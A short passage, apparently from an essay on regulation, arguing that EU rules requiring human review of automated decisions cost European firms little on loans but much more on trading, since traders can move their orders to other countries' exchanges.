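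A European firm could still lose business outside the EU. If it uses the same human-reviewed process in Brazil as in Germany, it pays for reviewers that a Brazilian competitor may not need. This would hardly matter if review added only a few dollars to the cost of a $10,000 loan. A law requiring a person to approve every trade would matter much more, because traders can take their orders to another country's exchange, as they did when they left London's trading floor for Frankfurt's electronic exchange.
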